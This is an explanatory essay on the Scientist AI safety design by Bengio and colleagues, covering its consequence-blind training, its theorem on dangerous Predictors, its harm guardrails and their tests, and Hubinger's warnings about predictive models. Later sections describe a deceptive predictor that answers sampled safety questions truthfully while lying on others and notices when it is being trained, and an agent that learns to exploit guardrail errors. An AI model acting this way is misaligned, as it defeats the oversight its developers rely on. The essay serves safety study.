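Bengio and colleagues also state the ban mathematically. If future outcomes are swapped in a way that changes neither the past nor any prior probability, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

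They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. A real Predictor will lose it through ordinary errors, so they require it only of the training process. They haven't yet worked out exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the simple ban on scoring consequences.

### How rare are dangerous networks?

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of a harm the designers have named. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a 55 per cent probability. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing the answer would cause the harm, so the system withholds the answer.

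Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any error level among randomly initialised networks, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a level. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

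The proof takes a few lines. The hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues' arguments for this, some of them mathematical, rest on further assumptions.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each mistake had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw could cause all the mistakes. If, at some level of error, one network in 10,000 underestimates the harm of flattery in every conversation, R is at least 10⁻⁴.

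They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous networks. That is a good reason to think training won't search for them systematically, but it could still favour them by accident. It is also not easy to test whether dangerous networks are rare. Finding many of them at one level of error would refute the claim that they are rare at that level, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. Random initialisation almost never produces a network that predicts well, so direct sampling can't measure R at the levels of error that matter most.

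The theorem defines danger by the exact Bayesian posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If the data make a pistol look like a hair dryer, a Predictor that classifies it as a hair dryer counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude both such honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their guarantee.

### How cautious should the guardrail be?

The guardrail in the 2026 design relies on the Predictor's estimate of harm, which is meant to be an average over theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studied a more cautious guardrail that uses the worst case among sufficiently probable theories. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a similar worst case to plan its own actions, whereas this guardrail uses it only to veto another agent's actions.

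Suppose an agent proposes a switching command on the grid, and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a blackout | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 20% | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |

The average chance of a blackout is 15.6 per cent. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can instead use the forecast of the theory with the largest product, which here is C's 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this forecast is never below the true chance of harm, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. This is because the true theory becomes the most probable as data accumulate, and a false theory can then have the largest product only if it predicts more harm than the true one.

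An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action depends on what came before. The true theory may then never become the most probable, as with the untried lever. But with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, because the inverse of its posterior doesn't rise on average. Similarly, a gambler without favourable odds has at most a 1 per cent chance of multiplying his stake by 100.

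The guardrail therefore keeps several theories and uses the highest forecast of harm among them. It chooses them by the same rule as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, so it keeps more theories when α is smaller. With α = 0.2 it keeps A and B and reports 20 per cent. With α = 0.05 it also keeps C and reports 90 per cent. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the probability that the guardrail ever underestimates the harm of an action is at most δ.

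The test of these guardrails used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a limit, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 pulls, and a guardrail blocked any pull whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a threshold.

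- With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost everything. There were few explosions but also little reward.
- With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. It usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding.
- With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply used the average over theories.

The experiment had 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start. A 99 per cent chance of never underestimating the danger would require α to be below about one in 100,000. At that setting, the guardrail is safe mainly because it lets the agent do almost nothing. In this experiment, worst-case caution had no clear advantage over the average at any setting that left the agent useful.

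The researchers also tried a guardrail that knew the true theory. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the agent still died often, because 25 pulls with a 10 per cent risk each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Small risks can also accumulate in the 2026 design. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and those effects add up, the odds rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when the Predictor is exactly right.

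### Predictors that imitate agents

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider the risks of using a powerful predictor to do useful work. A predictor with no goals can still produce dangerous text if it correctly predicts what a dangerous author would write. This risk increases as users ask for more impressive work.

For example, suppose a predictor gives a 1 per cent chance that a malign superintelligent AI already exists, and a user asks it to predict a document of a certain quality.

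| Document | Chance that it appears without the AI | Chance that it appears with the AI | Chance that the AI exists, given the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful report | 20% | 50% | 2.5% |
| A solution that has defeated everyone | 0.1% | 50% | 83% |

If the AI is also the most likely author of such a solution, an accurate prediction of the second document will mostly imitate the AI's writing, including any hidden trap. Hubinger and colleagues still see a use for such predictors. If the predictor assigns a probability well below 50 per cent to such an AI existing, predictions conditional on a good outcome can still do much better than hoping for one.

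Bengio and colleagues can reply that their Predictor estimates whether statements are true rather than continuing documents. Anything a malign AI wrote would enter the data only as a record that someone wrote it. They add that if the Predictor assigns some probability to the presence of such an AI, it should also assign some to harm from it, which would make the guardrail stricter.

This reply is strong as long as users ask only factual questions. But users can also turn the Predictor into a language model, using a method described in the 2026 paper. They ask for the probability of each possible next word in a document, choose a word according to those probabilities, and repeat. Anyone with unrestricted access could therefore make the Predictor write as any author it can predict, including the malign AI. Labelling the data makes imitation a separate kind of question but doesn't remove the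 Predictor's ability to imitate, so the protection depends on who can ask questions and on what the guardrail blocks.

Hubinger and colleagues also warn that the predictor may itself be a deceptive agent. It would predict accurately in training because this served its own aims, and its error could be as low as an honest network's. Such an agent would benefit from knowing when it was in training. LawZero reports an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers masked some of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model read a sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained. The experiment tested only whether models notice the disturbance, not whether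 they behave differently because of it.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a deceptive Predictor would have to make many false safety judgements that are consistent with each other. Their training objective must include safety questions, so these false judgements would increase the Predictor's error. The Explainer's stated reasons also feed into the answers, so reasons that don't support the conclusion would increase the error too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, a problem they say they have only partly solved.

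In the mathematics, deception clearly raises the error, because the error covers every relevant safety question. A real training run can include only a small sample of those questions. A network that recognised the sampled questions could answer them truthfully and give false answers only to others, much as the beings in the malign prior argument give false answers only for important decisions.

### Beside Hibbard's learner

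| | Hibbard's learner | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What training or search optimises | A program's prior times its fit to a finished history | The match between the network's answers and the Bayesian posterior for fixed data |
| Whether consequences affect the score | No, by definition | No, if the engineers obey the ban |
| How good the approximation must be | Exact | Imperfect, if dangerous networks are rare and training doesn't favour them |
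| What happens inside an agent | A second agent plans with the reported model, without a safety proof | A guardrail can veto actions, but the agent has no safety proof |

The Scientist AI handles gaps in the data better, because its probabilities should show when a question, such as what lever c does, is still open. Hibbard has the stronger argument against extra actions, because he specifies every step of his learner's calculation. Bengio and colleagues specify what training should reward, so they must argue about what kind of network that training will produce.

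Neither design stops someone from turning the model into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could ask the Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, follow the answer, enter the result and ask again. This loop supplies the planning that the network lacks and takes very little extra code. A more accurate Predictor would make the resulting agent more capable, whatever its goal.

The safer version uses the Predictor as a guardrail inside the agent's loop. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that might propose installing a software patch, with the Predictor estimating the likely consequences. The design adds independent verification and operational controls, because the Predictor is only one part of a safe system. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents. If engineers also trained the Predictor on the results of the loop, it would learn from the consequences of its own answers,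 which the design forbids.

An agent that learns from experience could also learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates one in a million kinds of grid command as harmless. An operator choosing commands for ordinary reasons might never use that kind, but an agent that gets more reward whenever a command passes the guardrail could learn to look for it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the system that estimates its risks.
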